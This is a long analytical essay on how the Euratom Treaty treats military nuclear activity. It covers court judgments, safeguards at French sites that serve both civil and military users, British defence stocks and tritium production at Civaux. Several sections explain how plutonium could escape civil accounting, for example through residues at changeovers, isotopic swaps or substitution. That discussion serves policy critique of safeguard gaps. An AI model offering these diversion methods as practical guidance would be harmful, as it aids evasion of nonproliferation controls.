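Article 84 exempts some defence material from safeguards, subject to conditions about processing and storage. The exemption and its conditions would be unnecessary if the treaty already excluded everything military, and courts usually avoid a reading that makes a clause pointless. Article 84 also limits only safeguards, so a lawyer would ordinarily infer that the other chapters, including the health chapter at issue in the Jason case, apply to defence material without any such limit.

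The judgment can be defended against this objection because drafters often add a clause as a precaution, and a French government facing a suspicious Assembly had good reason to want one. These reasons may account for the clause, but they do not explain why it is so narrow.

The other defence is that Article 84 still determines when nuclear material leaves the civil side, while the Court's exclusion applies to everything beyond that point. The treaty has to fix the point because civil plants sometimes handle material that will end up in weapons.

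This would reconcile the two, provided the Court's "military sphere" starts no earlier than the special processing in Article 84. The judges did not define the sphere, and in Jason's case they did not have to, because nobody disputed that the reactor was military. The definition matters for plutonium that a plant has set aside for warheads but still keeps in a civil store. Inspectors may count it under Article 84, unless setting it aside is itself a military activity and so outside the treaty.

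Under the broadest reading of the exclusion, a company could declare plutonium for reactor fuel, secretly supply it to a weapons programme, and then claim that the treaty did not apply because the use was military. Article 77 is meant to catch that kind of diversion. The exclusion therefore cannot cover material that its holder has declared for civil use, and it makes sense for Article 84 to govern the transfer of such material to military use.

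The 2005 judgment also fits awkwardly with the one against France in 1971. In the earlier case the Court insisted that powers could return to the states only through an express provision of the treaty. In 2005 it held, without an express provision, that a whole field of activity had never come under the treaty. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, since a state cannot take back a power it never gave away. But the Court resolved doubts in favour of the Community in 1971, and resolved a larger one in favour of the states in 2005. The later judgment does give a reason, which nobody gave in 1971, why the Commission could not have required the CEA to offer its weapons plutonium to the Supply Agency.

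### Geelhoed's narrower solution

Leendert Geelhoed, the advocate general who advised the judges, had proposed a middle course on 2 December 2004. He thought the Commission was entitled to examine plans for disposing of military waste, because member states should cooperate as far as defence secrecy allows. Before the judgment, Nuclear Engineering International reported that under his proposal governments would have to hand over data unless doing so compromised "the essential interests of national security".

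The judges objected that the treaty has no rules on how a state may invoke and protect its defence interests. Without such rules, they saw no legal basis for deciding on disclosures case by case, and concluded that the treaty does not cover military activity at all. The premise is reasonable, but it does not settle the choice between the two solutions, because both read something unwritten into the treaty. Geelhoed's secrecy exception to Article 37 was a smaller addition than the Court's limit on the entire treaty.

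It would have had its own drawbacks. Someone would have to judge whether a government's claim of secrecy was genuine, perhaps without seeing the secret. Waste data can also reveal something about the reactor that produced it, and Geelhoed himself later acknowledged a possible risk of "reverse engineering". Still, a government could often deal with this risk by leaving out the sensitive figures, and Article 37 requires only general data.

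The three positions have quite different consequences:

| | Article 84 on its own | Geelhoed's opinion | The Court's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state may keep back | Certain defence material, from safeguards | Information that would harm essential security interests | All military activity, from the whole treaty |
| What has to be true | The material is in special processing, or in a military store afterwards | Disclosing this particular information would do harm | The activity is military |
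| What happens to health and waste rules at a military site | They apply | They apply, subject to secrecy | They do not apply |

With an exemption like Article 84 or the one Geelhoed proposed, the treaty applies unless the state can give a reason why it should not. If military activities are excluded from the treaty's scope, the state needs to show only that the activity is military, however harmless the information is. The Court's decision was a surprise after Geelhoed's advice, and according to Verdú Baeza, the French commentator Gervasoni thought that even Britain and France could hardly have foreseen it.

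### HMS Tireless at Gibraltar

A second case showed that a government might be free to refuse even a small disclosure under the treaty. In May 2000 the British submarine HMS *Tireless* reached Gibraltar with a crack in its reactor's cooling circuit and stayed for a year of repairs. The port was not cleared for reactor repairs, and the navy reclassified it after the submarine had moored. The navy's rules then required a protection zone with a radius of ten kilometres. Verdú Baeza points out that most of the people within that distance lived in Spain, where the British emergency arrangements did not apply. The Spanish towns around the bay had more than 200,000 inhabitants.

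Environmental groups on both sides of the border complained to the Commission, which eventually sued Britain under a 1989 directive. The directive requires members to tell people likely to be affected by a radiological emergency, in advance, what to do if one happens. Britain first answered that the treaty did not apply. It also claimed that a public safety plan for Gibraltar was available in the public library. Verdú Baeza writes that Gibraltar has no "public library" as such, and that he could not find the plan in the libraries that were open to the public.

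Geelhoed looked for a way to distinguish this case from Jason. The directive rested on Article 31, which covers basic health standards, rather than Article 37. The information was also much less sensitive, since it covered basic facts about radiation, the emergency measures and advice on how to behave. He thought posting a copy of the safety plan to the people of Gibraltar who might be affected would have been enough and would not have threatened national defence. But he concluded on 1 December 2005 that the Jason judgment was too categorical to allow an exception. Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005) reported his regret at the result.

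The Court agreed with his conclusion on 9 March 2006, in Case C-65/04. It treated the military origin of the nuclear energy as the only relevant fact and held that none of the treaty's provisions apply to military uses. A directive cannot apply more broadly than the treaty article it is based on, so the 1989 directive did not apply either.

National defence hardly required this result, since a leaflet with advice to stay indoors contains no reactor secrets. Verdú Baeza argues that informing the public may even strengthen a state's security. France again intervened in support of Britain. Spain did not intervene, although it had often joined cases that touched on Gibraltar, and it had already refused a request from the regional government of Andalusia to sue Britain. Verdú Baeza attributes this to the good relations between José María Aznar's government and Tony Blair's. As a result, nobody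 asked the judges what a member state owes its neighbours when a military accident could affect them across the border.

### Weapons factories and a dockyard

English judges adopted total exclusion four years before the Court did. In March 2000 the Environment Agency, the regulator for England and Wales, authorised the disposal of radioactive waste from Aldermaston and Burghfield, where Britain makes and services its Trident warheads. Emanuela Marchiori, an Italian living in Reading, and a company formed by anti-nuclear campaigners challenged the authorisation, according to *Trident nuclear missiles and environment law*, a note by the law firm CMS.

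They relied on the justification test in a 1980 Euratom directive, which allows an activity that exposes people to radiation only if its advantages justify the exposure. The High Court rejected their claim on 29 March 2001. The judge found it striking that the treaty's recitals and list of tasks never mention nuclear weapons, although a few states already had them in 1957. Estates Gazette reports that he also took Ruling 1/78 to show that Euratom's real concern was a nuclear common market with no connection to military uses. That puts too much weight on the ruling, which dealt with a convention on material for peaceful purposes and so could not show whether the treaty was also limited to peaceful purposes.

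The case does, however, contain the best practical argument for excluding military activity. To apply the justification test to Aldermaston, a regulator or court would have to decide whether the advantages of nuclear weapons outweigh the harm from the waste. Few governments would let the Commission take part in that decision. Geelhoed's secrecy exception would not have solved this problem, because the problem does not concern secrecy. A court could have solved it by excluding military activity only from the justification test and keeping the duty to report waste.

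The Court of Appeal dismissed the challenge in *Marchiori v The Environment Agency* (2002). By then the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that it disagreed with the High Court, according to a question in Hansard for 3 December 2001. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, noted the Commission's view and repeated that the treaty does not apply to military activities.

The Commission continued to press the point at Devonport, where the private company Devonport Dockyards Ltd refitted nuclear submarines. In April 2003 it formally accused Britain of authorising the disposal of the dockyard's waste without notifying the Commission or applying the justification test. Britain answered that the project was military, Agence Europe (2003) reported. The European Commission (2003) announced on 16 October that it would take Britain to the Court for failing to consult it. Its spokesman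 maintained that the treaty's health chapter covers both civilian and military waste, according to Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice*. Eighteen months later the Jason judgment ruled out that argument. It also made the dockyard's ownership largely irrelevant, because the Court's test depends on what the nuclear energy is for, which can be military even when a private company does the work.

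### What neighbouring states lost

InforMEA (2005) describes the Jason judgment as opening a gap in European safeguards on radioactive waste. The gap is wider than waste, because the exclusion applies to the whole health chapter. For military activities, other members can no longer rely on:

- **Article 34**, under which a state that plans particularly dangerous experiments must consult the Commission on extra safety measures, and needs its assent if the effects could reach other members. A nuclear test is the obvious example.
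- **Article 37**, with its data on waste plans and the Commission's opinion on them.
- **Article 38**, which lets the Commission issue an urgent directive ordering a state to stop breaches of the basic radiation standards.
- **The directives based on Article 31**, including those on dose limits, emergency plans and warnings to the public.

Under the one protection that survived, members must monitor the general level of radioactivity in their air, water and soil (Article 35) and report it to the Commission. Geelhoed noted that these totals will inevitably include radioactivity from military sources, so the Commission may learn that a river has become more radioactive. But it has no right under the treaty to ask a military site in advance what it plans to discharge.

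In both cases the Court insisted that protecting health and the environment from military nuclear energy remained vitally important, and it suggested that the Community might legislate under the EC Treaty instead. Nuclear Engineering International called this "a chink of light" for the Commission, though such legislation would need support in the Council. Using the EC Treaty also raised a legal difficulty because, as Verdú Baeza recalls, the Court had held in 1991 that Article 31 of the Euratom Treaty was the proper basis for rules on radioactive contamination. Arguably, this no longer matters for military sources, since the Euratom Treaty does not cover them.

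EC environmental law already offered something close to Geelhoed's solution. The directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2003, covers the dismantling of most reactors and requires a state to consult other member states that a project could significantly affect. A state may exempt defence projects only case by case, and only if it considers that an assessment would harm the project's defence purpose. Because the state itself judges that harm, a determined government can still avoid an assessment.

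International agreements offer limited help. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to consult their neighbours on new nuclear installations, but it covers only civil power plants on land. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident also covers naval reactors, but it applies only once an accident threatens to spread radioactivity across a border.

Ireland brought arbitration proceedings against Britain under the Convention on the Law of the Sea over a civil plutonium fuel plant at Sellafield. The Court held in May 2006 that Ireland had breached both the EC and Euratom treaties by doing so, edie reported. Members had promised not to take disputes about those treaties to any other tribunal. A purely military site might be easier to challenge in this respect, since a dispute about it would not concern the Euratom Treaty. However, the EC Treaty could still prevent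 a challenge, and the Convention's marine environment rules do not apply to warships.

National law also still applied to military nuclear sites. The Environment Agency regulated the waste from Aldermaston throughout the Marchiori litigation. In France, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an order on radiological emergencies issued on 7 April 2005, five days before the Jason judgment, covered both defence and civil installations. But such rules make a state answerable to its own regulators and courts, and give neighbouring governments no say in what the rules require or whether anyone enforces them.

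Neighbouring states can also negotiate, as Britain and Spain did over nuclear submarines at Gibraltar. They exchanged letters on 27 February and 8 March 2006, the second a day before the *Tireless* judgment. Verdú Baeza considers the resulting agreement plainly inadequate because it allows Britain to keep repairing nuclear submarines there without clear criteria for what it must tell nearby residents.

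## Inspecting sites that serve both civil and military users

The Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that the Euratom Treaty does not cover military activity, but it did not define where that activity begins. By then, inspectors had needed a working definition for decades, because some French and British plants handled material for both the armed forces and power stations. The Commission had given them one in a 1976 regulation, which the Council approved. Two later rewrites of the regulation kept its main terms.

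### Assigned, liable to be assigned, and civil

Article 35 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) in effect divides nuclear material in France and Britain into three groups:

- **Assigned material.** The regulation does not apply to material, plants or parts of plants "assigned to meet defence requirements".
- **Material "liable to be assigned".** The Commission and the state agree how far the rules apply and by what procedures.
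- **Civil material.** The ordinary accounting rules apply, even inside a plant that also does military work.

The state makes the assignment. It does not have to give a reason or get the Commission's approval, and it can assign material at any stage of processing.

This exemption is wider than the one in Article 84 of the treaty. Under the regulation, a government can exempt plutonium in a civil store from inspection by assigning it to defence, even before any special processing has begun. The regulation also exempts plants, while Article 84 mentions only materials.

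Governments approved Article 35 and seem to have understood the military exemption broadly. In the Dáil Éireann's *Written Answers* (1997), the Irish government described materials and facilities "intended for military purposes" as outside Euratom's scope. There was a reasonable argument that Article 35 went too far, since a regulation cannot override the treaty it is based on, but the 2005 judgment makes this narrower reading of the exemption harder to defend.

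The Commission has some influence over sites with both civil and military users, because it and the state must agree on the inspection procedures. However, a state that dislikes the Commission's terms can end the negotiation by assigning the material entirely to defence.

### Plants that are only partly or sometimes military

The regulation has two rules for mixed plants. The first covers plants that handle only civil material at some times and only potential defence material at others. The operator must still declare the plant's basic technical characteristics, and the Commission sets plant-specific rules on matters such as where to measure the material and how often to count it. The second rule applies the same duties, "with exceptions for reasons of national security", to plants that process both kinds of material at once and to which the state may restrict access. Under both rules, the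 civil material stays in the accounts, and a state cannot remove it by assigning the whole plant to defence.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005) kept these rules almost word for word. The current regulation, in force since July 2025, made more changes:

| | No 3227/76, Article 35 | No 302/2005, Article 34 | 2025/974, Article 39 |
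|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | France and Britain | France and Britain | France |
| Procedures for material liable to be assigned | Commission and state agree them | The same | The same, but inspectors keep the power to check civil material |
| Stores that hold both kinds of material | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Plants being dismantled | No special rule | No special rule | The agreed procedures must cover them |
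| General descriptions of nuclear sites | Not yet required anywhere | Required, except in France and Britain | Required, except in France |

The new wording on inspectors gives the European Commission a basis for rejecting any procedure that would keep it from civil material. France also benefits, because the Commission can now agree, case by case, that its inspectors will see "specific records" instead of a plant's ordinary shipping documents, which could presumably reveal too much about a military customer.

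Operators have had little public guidance on inspections at sites with both civil and military users. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2005), a set of guidelines on the 2005 regulation, omits Chapter VI, which covers nuclear-weapon states. The guidelines state that they leave out articles that had not changed, so the omission need not be a sign of secrecy.

The accounts also became less detailed. In 1976 operators had to record how they meant to use their material and report that use whenever the material moved between plants. The 2005 regulation dropped these requirements, and the guidelines treat the declaration of use as part of the description of the plant. Since Euratom defines diversion as a departure from the declared use, a vaguer declaration makes diversion harder to identify.

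### Reprocessing at Marcoule

The UP1 plant at Marcoule reprocessed fuel for both EDF and the weapons programme. The CEA had a reason to process the two kinds of fuel at different times, because plutonium from fuel that had spent a long time in a power reactor would have degraded the purer weapons material. If it did so, UP1 came under the rule for plants that alternate between civil and military work.

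Inspectors can follow the civil fuel fairly well. EDF must calculate how much plutonium its fuel contains and report it by the time the fuel leaves the reactor's accounting area. UP1 then measures the plutonium after dissolving the fuel, and inspectors can compare the two figures. The separated plutonium stays in the civil accounts until the state assigns it to defence, when those accounts should show a decrease.

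Changing from civil to military work is harder to check. Suppose 400 kilograms of civil plutonium enter the plant, operators measure 397 in the product and the waste, and 3 remain in the pipes and tanks. If the next batch is military, it may flush out those 3 kilograms and carry them into the weapons programme. The civil books would show 3 kilograms unaccounted for, as they would after a measurement error. Two such changeovers a year would supply enough plutonium for one French bomb, which uses about 5 kilograms.

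The remedy is to clean out the plant and count the material before each changeover between civil and military work, which takes time and money. This does not work when a plant processes civil and military material at once, because inspectors would need to know how much military plutonium went in, and the exemption covers that information.

The accounts also treat all plutonium as one category, so a kilogram with 99 per cent plutonium-239 counts the same as a kilogram with 70 per cent. A state could swap a kilogram of high-purity plutonium from the civil store for a kilogram of poorer material without changing the total. Inspectors can catch this by asking for the isotopic composition, which operators must provide if they have recorded it. Such records for EDF's early reactors could also help to settle how much weapons plutonium those reactors made.

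UP1 closed in 1997, but dismantling such a plant raises the problem again, because workers may recover plutonium from the equipment without being able to tell which customer it belonged to. It therefore makes sense that the 2025 regulation requires agreed procedures for plants being dismantled.

### France's agreement with the IAEA

France has a second set of inspectors, from the IAEA, under a voluntary offer, an agreement in which a nuclear-weapon state opens some of its civil plants to the agency without having to. The government explained its reasons to parliament in the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France* (1980). Some exporting countries required all their customers, including nuclear-armed ones, to accept checks, and France wanted a legal arrangement ready for imports on those terms. France alone would decide whether to accept such imports.

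The IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981) leaves most of the choices to France. France designates the material and lists the plants that hold it, and the IAEA chooses which of these plants to inspect. France can remove a plant from the list at any time, and can withdraw material from the agreement, as long as it tells the IAEA and the Community beforehand. It can also object to individual inspectors and insist that the IAEA read sensitive design information on French or Community premises.

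For the members without nuclear weapons, the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) leaves much less to the state:

| | France | Members without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | What France designates | All material in all peaceful nuclear activities |
| What the IAEA verifies | That nobody withdraws the material from civil use, except as the agreement allows | That nobody diverts the material to nuclear explosives |
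| Military use | France may withdraw material after giving notice | Only uses other than explosives, under an arrangement with the IAEA |

The non-nuclear-weapon states also have a military exemption. If Germany wanted to fuel a submarine reactor, it could take the uranium out of safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the uranium was not under a peaceful-use commitment and would not be used in a weapon. Germany would not need the IAEA's approval for the military activity or have to share classified information about it. But the agreement requires that the IAEA be kept informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

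A military exemption can therefore include a running total of exempt material and a rule on its re-entry. The amount of plutonium in France's weapons programme reveals more than the amount of uranium in a submarine, and France could object to declaring it for that reason. But in 1956 Bourgès-Maunoury was prepared to declare such totals.

### British withdrawals and the change of 1998

Britain belonged to Euratom from 1973 to 2020, and its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA took effect in August 1978. The agreement covered all nuclear material in Britain except what the government excluded for national security, while the French agreement covers only what France puts forward. Like the French agreement, it used one list of the plants subject to the agreement and another of those the IAEA had picked for inspection (European Commission, 1979).

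Britain could also withdraw material from safeguards after giving notice. In its Strategic Defence Review of July 1998, the government said it would no longer withdraw material for use in nuclear weapons. Any later withdrawals would involve small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives, and the government would publish the details.

The review also published the size of the British defence stock, something France has never done for its own:

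| Material | Defence stock in 1998 | Surplus to defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 7.6 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes, of which 0.3 was weapons-grade |
| Highly enriched uranium | 21.9 tonnes | None |
| Other uranium | 15,000 tonnes | More than 9,000 tonnes |

Britain placed the surplus plutonium under Euratom safeguards. About 4.1 tonnes of it was not weapons-grade, so more than half of the plutonium Britain had kept from inspectors as defence material was poorly suited to its weapons. A state that can exempt material freely has little reason to review what it has exempted. Britain reviewed its stock only when a new government decided that openness mattered more than the option of using the material.

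This was a policy change, so a later government could have reversed it without amending the agreement. It still shows that a nuclear-armed state can publish its totals and stop drawing on civil stocks while keeping an arsenal.

### How civil material can free other material for weapons

Even perfect accounts would not prevent uranium imported for peaceful use from indirectly helping a military programme. A country might mine 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year and burn all of it in power stations. If its army wanted 200 tonnes, the country could import 200 tonnes on condition that it used them peacefully, put all of them into the power stations, and give the army 200 tonnes from its own mines. Every declaration would be true and the country would have kept its promise to the supplier, but the imports would have allowed it to supply the army without shutting down a reactor.

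This is the substitution problem, and the French government described its legal basis openly. In a 1980 memorandum in the Sénat, it assured parliament that promises of peaceful use did not obstruct the military programme, which would use France's own facilities and material "libres d'emploi" (material free of such promises). France reserved the right to exclude that material from all inspection.

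Nuclear accounting makes substitution easier because the conditions apply to quantities of material rather than to particular atoms. Under the 1976 and 2005 regulations, operators had to record material with foreign conditions separately, but they could normally mix it physically with other material. If an operator puts 30 tonnes of uranium with conditions into a tank with 70 tonnes of uranium without conditions, it can draw off 70 tonnes as uranium without conditions, whichever atoms are in it.

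Holders can also exchange conditions between batches in different places. A French company with 10 tonnes of restricted uranium might swap conditions with a German company that has 10 tonnes of equivalent free uranium. France then has 10 tonnes of free uranium, although no material has moved. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes the new rules on such exchanges as consistent with longstanding practice. The exchanges save companies from shipping identical material across Europe. Each one needs authorisation, so the Commission can at least see where free material is accumulating.

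Pierrelatte relied on a more direct form of civil help when it made weapons uranium from Eurodif's 3.5 per cent product. Making a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 190 separative work units. It takes about 54 if Pierrelatte starts with 32 kilograms of Eurodif's product and returns the other 31 kilograms at about the natural concentration, because the civil plant has already done more than two-thirds of the work.

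In this case the material does cross into military use and should appear in the accounting records, but the usual measure of strategic value, the effective kilogram, makes the transfer look trivial. The 32 kilograms transferred count as 0.04 effective kilograms, while the one kilogram of weapons uranium produced from them counts as 0.81.

Better inspection would not solve the problem, because no operator has done anything inspectors are meant to detect. A supplier could refuse to sell to any country with a weapons programme, or require such a country to put all its material under safeguards. France's main suppliers did not insist on full safeguards, and if they had, France would presumably have bought elsewhere.

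### What Euratom can certify about France

The Commission presents its safeguards as an assurance that nobody diverts civil nuclear material in the European Union. For France, a clean report can support the conclusions that the civil accounts balance to within measurement error, that material from foreign suppliers has stayed within the agreed uses, and that plutonium from a German power station is still in civil hands.

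This last assurance matters a good deal to France's partners. Under the 2005 regulation, a company sending France more than one effective kilogram (1 kilogram of plutonium or 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent) had to notify the Commission at least eight working days before the material was packed. A German utility could therefore have its fuel reprocessed in France with some confidence that the plutonium would not secretly be used in a warhead.

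A clean report cannot establish how much fissile material France has in total, how much the state has assigned to defence, or whether all material that left military use has returned to the accounts. It also does not cover tritium, which is not nuclear material under the treaty, so EDF can make tritium for warheads at its Civaux power station without any entry in Euratom's accounts.

Euratom also has less information for detecting hidden activity in France. Elsewhere in the Community, each nuclear site must supply a general description of its buildings. According to the European Commission's guidelines, these descriptions should help the IAEA to conclude that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA can visit any building on the site, sometimes with only two hours' notice. Euratom does not require such descriptions from French sites. Inspections that find nothing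 wrong in France are therefore evidence only about the civil accounts, not about the whole country as they would be in Germany.

### Do civil checks constrain a nuclear-armed state?

Defenders of the system argue that inspecting French civil plants constrains France even though it can legally make weapons. Without inspections, France could have used any material in its power stations for bombs, including imported uranium and other countries' plutonium. Instead, it needed a separate supply of unrestricted material, and any large transfer from the civil stock would leave a discrepancy in the accounting records.

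This matters more when unrestricted material is scarce. It was not scarce in the 1960s, and civil inspections did not noticeably slow the growth of the French arsenal.

The case for this inspection arrangement has become stronger since France stopped making fissile material for weapons in 1996 and closed its last uranium mine in 2001. If France needed much more plutonium for warheads, the obvious source would be the civil industry, where inspectors count the stock. France could still assign that plutonium to military use, but would find it difficult to do so on a large scale without the Commission noticing.

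For now, though, France has no need to try, because its military plutonium stock is already much larger than its arsenal requires. The arsenal's size depends on French decisions about warheads, missiles and money, in which Euratom has no say.

The checks therefore mainly limit France's use of other countries' material and its ability to draw secretly on civil stocks. They are useful and put France at little military disadvantage. They would be more useful if France had to report the total amount of material it assigns to defence and the amount it returns, as a non-nuclear-weapon state already must for submarine fuel.

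## Tritium from a civil power station and the 2026 warhead increase

France could keep its present arsenal for decades without making more plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but it needs a regular supply of tritium. Half of any stock of tritium decays into helium in about 12.3 years. The half-life of plutonium-239 is about 24,000 years, and that of uranium-235 is about 700 million years.

Weapon designers use tritium to boost the fission stage of a warhead. They put tritium and deuterium gas into the plutonium core. Deuterium is a stable form of hydrogen. The first fissions heat the gas until the tritium and deuterium fuse, and each fusion releases a very fast neutron. These neutrons split many more plutonium atoms before the core blows itself apart. Boosting gives the same yield from less plutonium and a smaller warhead, which is useful when one missile carries several warheads.

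The share of a tritium stock left after *t* years is one half raised to the power *t*/12.3. If France made no more tritium, had none in reserve and needed the same amount in each of its estimated 290 warheads, the supply would shrink as follows:

| Years without new tritium | Share left | Warheads it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 per cent | 219 |
| 10 | 57 per cent | 165 |
| 20 | 32 per cent | 94 |

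Tritium decays at about 5.5 per cent a year, so a state that wants to keep a kilogram has to make about 55 grams every year. A stockpile can replace production only for a while. The Célestin reactors at Marcoule, which France built to make tritium, closed in 2009. By 2026, decay had left only about 38 per cent of whatever tritium France had when they closed.

### Lithium in the Civaux reactors

On 18 March 2024 the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, visited EDF's civil nuclear power station at Civaux, 35 kilometres south of Poitiers, and announced that its two reactors would irradiate lithium for the weapons programme. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement du ministre des Armées à la centrale EDF de Civaux* (2024), the state had been studying the idea since the 1990s. EDF's *Rapport annuel d’information du public relatif aux installations nucléaires de base* (2026) gives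 1997 and 1999 as the years the reactors were connected to the grid. EDF chose them partly because they are young enough to run for a long time.

When a neutron hits an atom of lithium-6, the atom splits into helium and tritium. In a note of 2 April 2024, EDF (2024) described how it would use this reaction:

1. The CEA supplies rods that contain lithium-6 in a ceramic, sealed inside two layers of metal.
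2. EDF puts the rods into the reactor while it is loading fuel. They go into empty guide tubes, the channels in a fuel assembly that can hold control rods.
3. The rods stay in the reactor for one fuel cycle, while it generates electricity as usual.
4. EDF unloads the fuel, takes out the rods, packs them and hands them back to the CEA.
5. The CEA extracts the tritium gas at its own facilities and uses it for defence.

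Each reactor holds 205 fuel assemblies, each with 25 guide tubes. Only 73 of the assemblies have control rods, so the other 132 have about 3,300 empty tubes between them. EDF expected to use a small part of this space.

The government already had another source of tritium. EDF described Civaux as a backup for the state's existing means but did not identify them. Étienne Dutheil, EDF's head of nuclear production, told reporters that the government wanted a second source besides the CEA to keep future leaders' options open (Bloomberg, 2024).

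### The regulator and the timetable

EDF needed permission from the nuclear safety authority, the ASN, now part of the larger ASNR. The authority judges whether the reactors remain safe with the lithium in them, not whether a civil power station should work for the armed forces.

EDF planned to submit its application in September 2024, expected the review to run into early 2025, and hoped to start tests that year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024) gives September 2024 as the expected approval date, but EDF's timetable is more reliable.

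As of late 2026, it is unclear whether the project has kept to that timetable. ASNR does not seem to have published a decision authorising the lithium, although it publishes decisions on much smaller changes. In June 2026, for example, *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-035071* (2026) allowed EDF to alter a routine temperature check on the emergency generators at Civaux and another plant, nearly eleven months after EDF had asked. ASNR might treat a file connected with nuclear weapons more discreetly, so the absence of a published decision is weak evidence of delay.

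EDF can insert the rods only when it loads fuel. The next shutdown of Civaux 1 is planned for February 2027, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n’est plus un problème selon l’ASNR*. If that reactor does not yet contain lithium, EDF will probably have to wait until then to insert it.

### What the treaty covers at Civaux

Lithium and tritium are outside the classes of material that safeguards cover, so France does not need the defence exemption to make tritium at Civaux. The fuel around the lithium remains under safeguards:

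| Material | Who handles it | Do safeguards apply? | Does the Community have title? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium fuel and the plutonium that forms in it | EDF | Yes | Yes |
| Lithium rods | The CEA supplies them; EDF loads and removes them | No | No |
| Tritium inside the used rods | EDF, then the CEA | No | No |
| Extracted tritium gas | The CEA | No | No |

If the rods contained natural uranium instead of lithium, inspectors would have to account for the plutonium that formed in them, and would see the stock fall when France assigned that plutonium to defence. With lithium, inspectors have nothing to record, even though the tritium it produces also goes into a warhead.

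The Council could not easily close this gap. It can add only fissile materials to the treaty's list, and tritium is not fissile because it cannot sustain a chain reaction. The member states would probably have to amend the treaty to cover tritium, and France could block the amendment.

French law is broader on this point. ARCEA/GAENA (2024), a group of retired CEA staff, reports that a 1980 law on the protection and control of nuclear materials covers fissile, fusion and fertile materials. According to the group's companion note, the five controlled materials include tritium and lithium-6. The Comité technique Euratom, a French body attached to the prime minister's office, is in charge of keeping track of them.

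The treaty could still affect the project through the fuel. If EDF had declared only electricity generation as the fuel's use, one could argue that the fuel now has a second, undeclared use, which would count as diversion. EDF could deal with this by declaring the irradiation.

Promises to foreign fuel suppliers are a more serious obstacle, because the neutrons that make the tritium come from the fuel. If a supplier's conditions exclude any military use, as those in Euratom's 1958 agreement with the United States did, running the reactor partly to supply a weapons programme arguably breaks them.

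The United States applies a strict rule of this kind to itself. It makes tritium in power reactors owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, but its policy bars those reactors from using uranium from civil enrichment plants. They use highly enriched uranium from surplus military stocks, diluted for use as reactor fuel. In its 2024 statements, EDF mentioned no such rule for Civaux. France could stay within the law by using fuel that carries no such conditions, if necessary after swapping the fuel's conditions with those of another batch.

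Keeping Civaux under civil rules has one advantage for France's neighbours. The treaty's health and waste rules should continue to apply to the power station's discharges, including any tritium that leaks from the rods, whereas under the Jason judgment a dedicated military reactor for tritium would have escaped them. A government could still try to argue that the irradiation is a separate military activity.

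### The objections to a military role

The energy branch of the CGT trade union condemned the plan three days after Lecornu's visit. FNME-CGT's *Faire l’électricité de France, pas la guerre !* (2024) linked the plan to what the union called the president's war propaganda. Another union, FNEM-FO (2024), was more measured but thought irradiating material for military purposes at Civaux raised many legitimate questions. It also noted that the state had asked for a permanent service.

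The local campaign group Collectif Loire Vienne Zéro nucléaire (2024) was indignant but not surprised, and objected to using a power station to make an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb. In October 2025 the *Gazette nucléaire* (2025), published by the scientists' group GSIEN, cited Civaux as a recent example of a link between civil and military nuclear power that it said no longer needed proving. The Phénix breeder reactor at Marcoule was probably an earlier example.

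On the day of the announcement, EDF (2024) said that the purpose of Civaux was still to generate electricity, that the reactors would stay under civil regulation, and that it had no plans to extend the work to other reactors. It later said that the project would not affect the safety of its staff. The government stressed long-term planning and national sovereignty, and called the project good news for local industry.

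These answers deal reasonably well with the practical worries, provided the regulator's review supports them, but they do less to answer the complaint about mixing civil and military roles. EDF is right that Civaux remains a civil installation in law. Its claim that there would be no military production on the site is harder to accept, because the tritium, a weapon ingredient, forms inside the Civaux reactors every fuel cycle, and the CEA only extracts it later.

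The best argument for the plan is cost, although neither EDF nor the ministry emphasized it. Civaux will run anyway, and building a new reactor to make a small quantity of tritium would be expensive. But the plan saves money by making the armed forces depend on a civil plant. If they come to rely on Civaux, a future government will find it harder to close the plant or let a safety problem keep it shut, whatever EDF or its regulator would prefer.

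### Macron's announcement

On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced at Île Longue, the base of France's nuclear-armed submarines, that the country would increase its number of nuclear warheads. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) places the speech in the context of the Russian threat to Europe and growing doubts about American protection. The speech's central idea was "forward deterrence", a larger role for French nuclear weapons in the defence of Europe. Under this policy, France may temporarily send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries. Macron listed eight countries as key partners, including Germany, Poland and Britain.

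Macron did not say how many warheads France would add. AP's *As Macron sets out his nuclear doctrine* puts the arsenal before the increase at an estimated 290 warheads, citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Federation of American Scientists. He also said France would no longer publish figures on its arsenal, according to L'Humanité (2026).

This ended a short period of relative openness. President Nicolas Sarkozy had disclosed in 2008 that France would have fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum, and his two successors confirmed the ceiling in 2015 and 2020. France kept its military stocks of fissile material secret. Outsiders could use the number of warheads to estimate how much of it was in use, but in future they will have to estimate the number of warheads as well.

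### Reusing material from dismantled warheads

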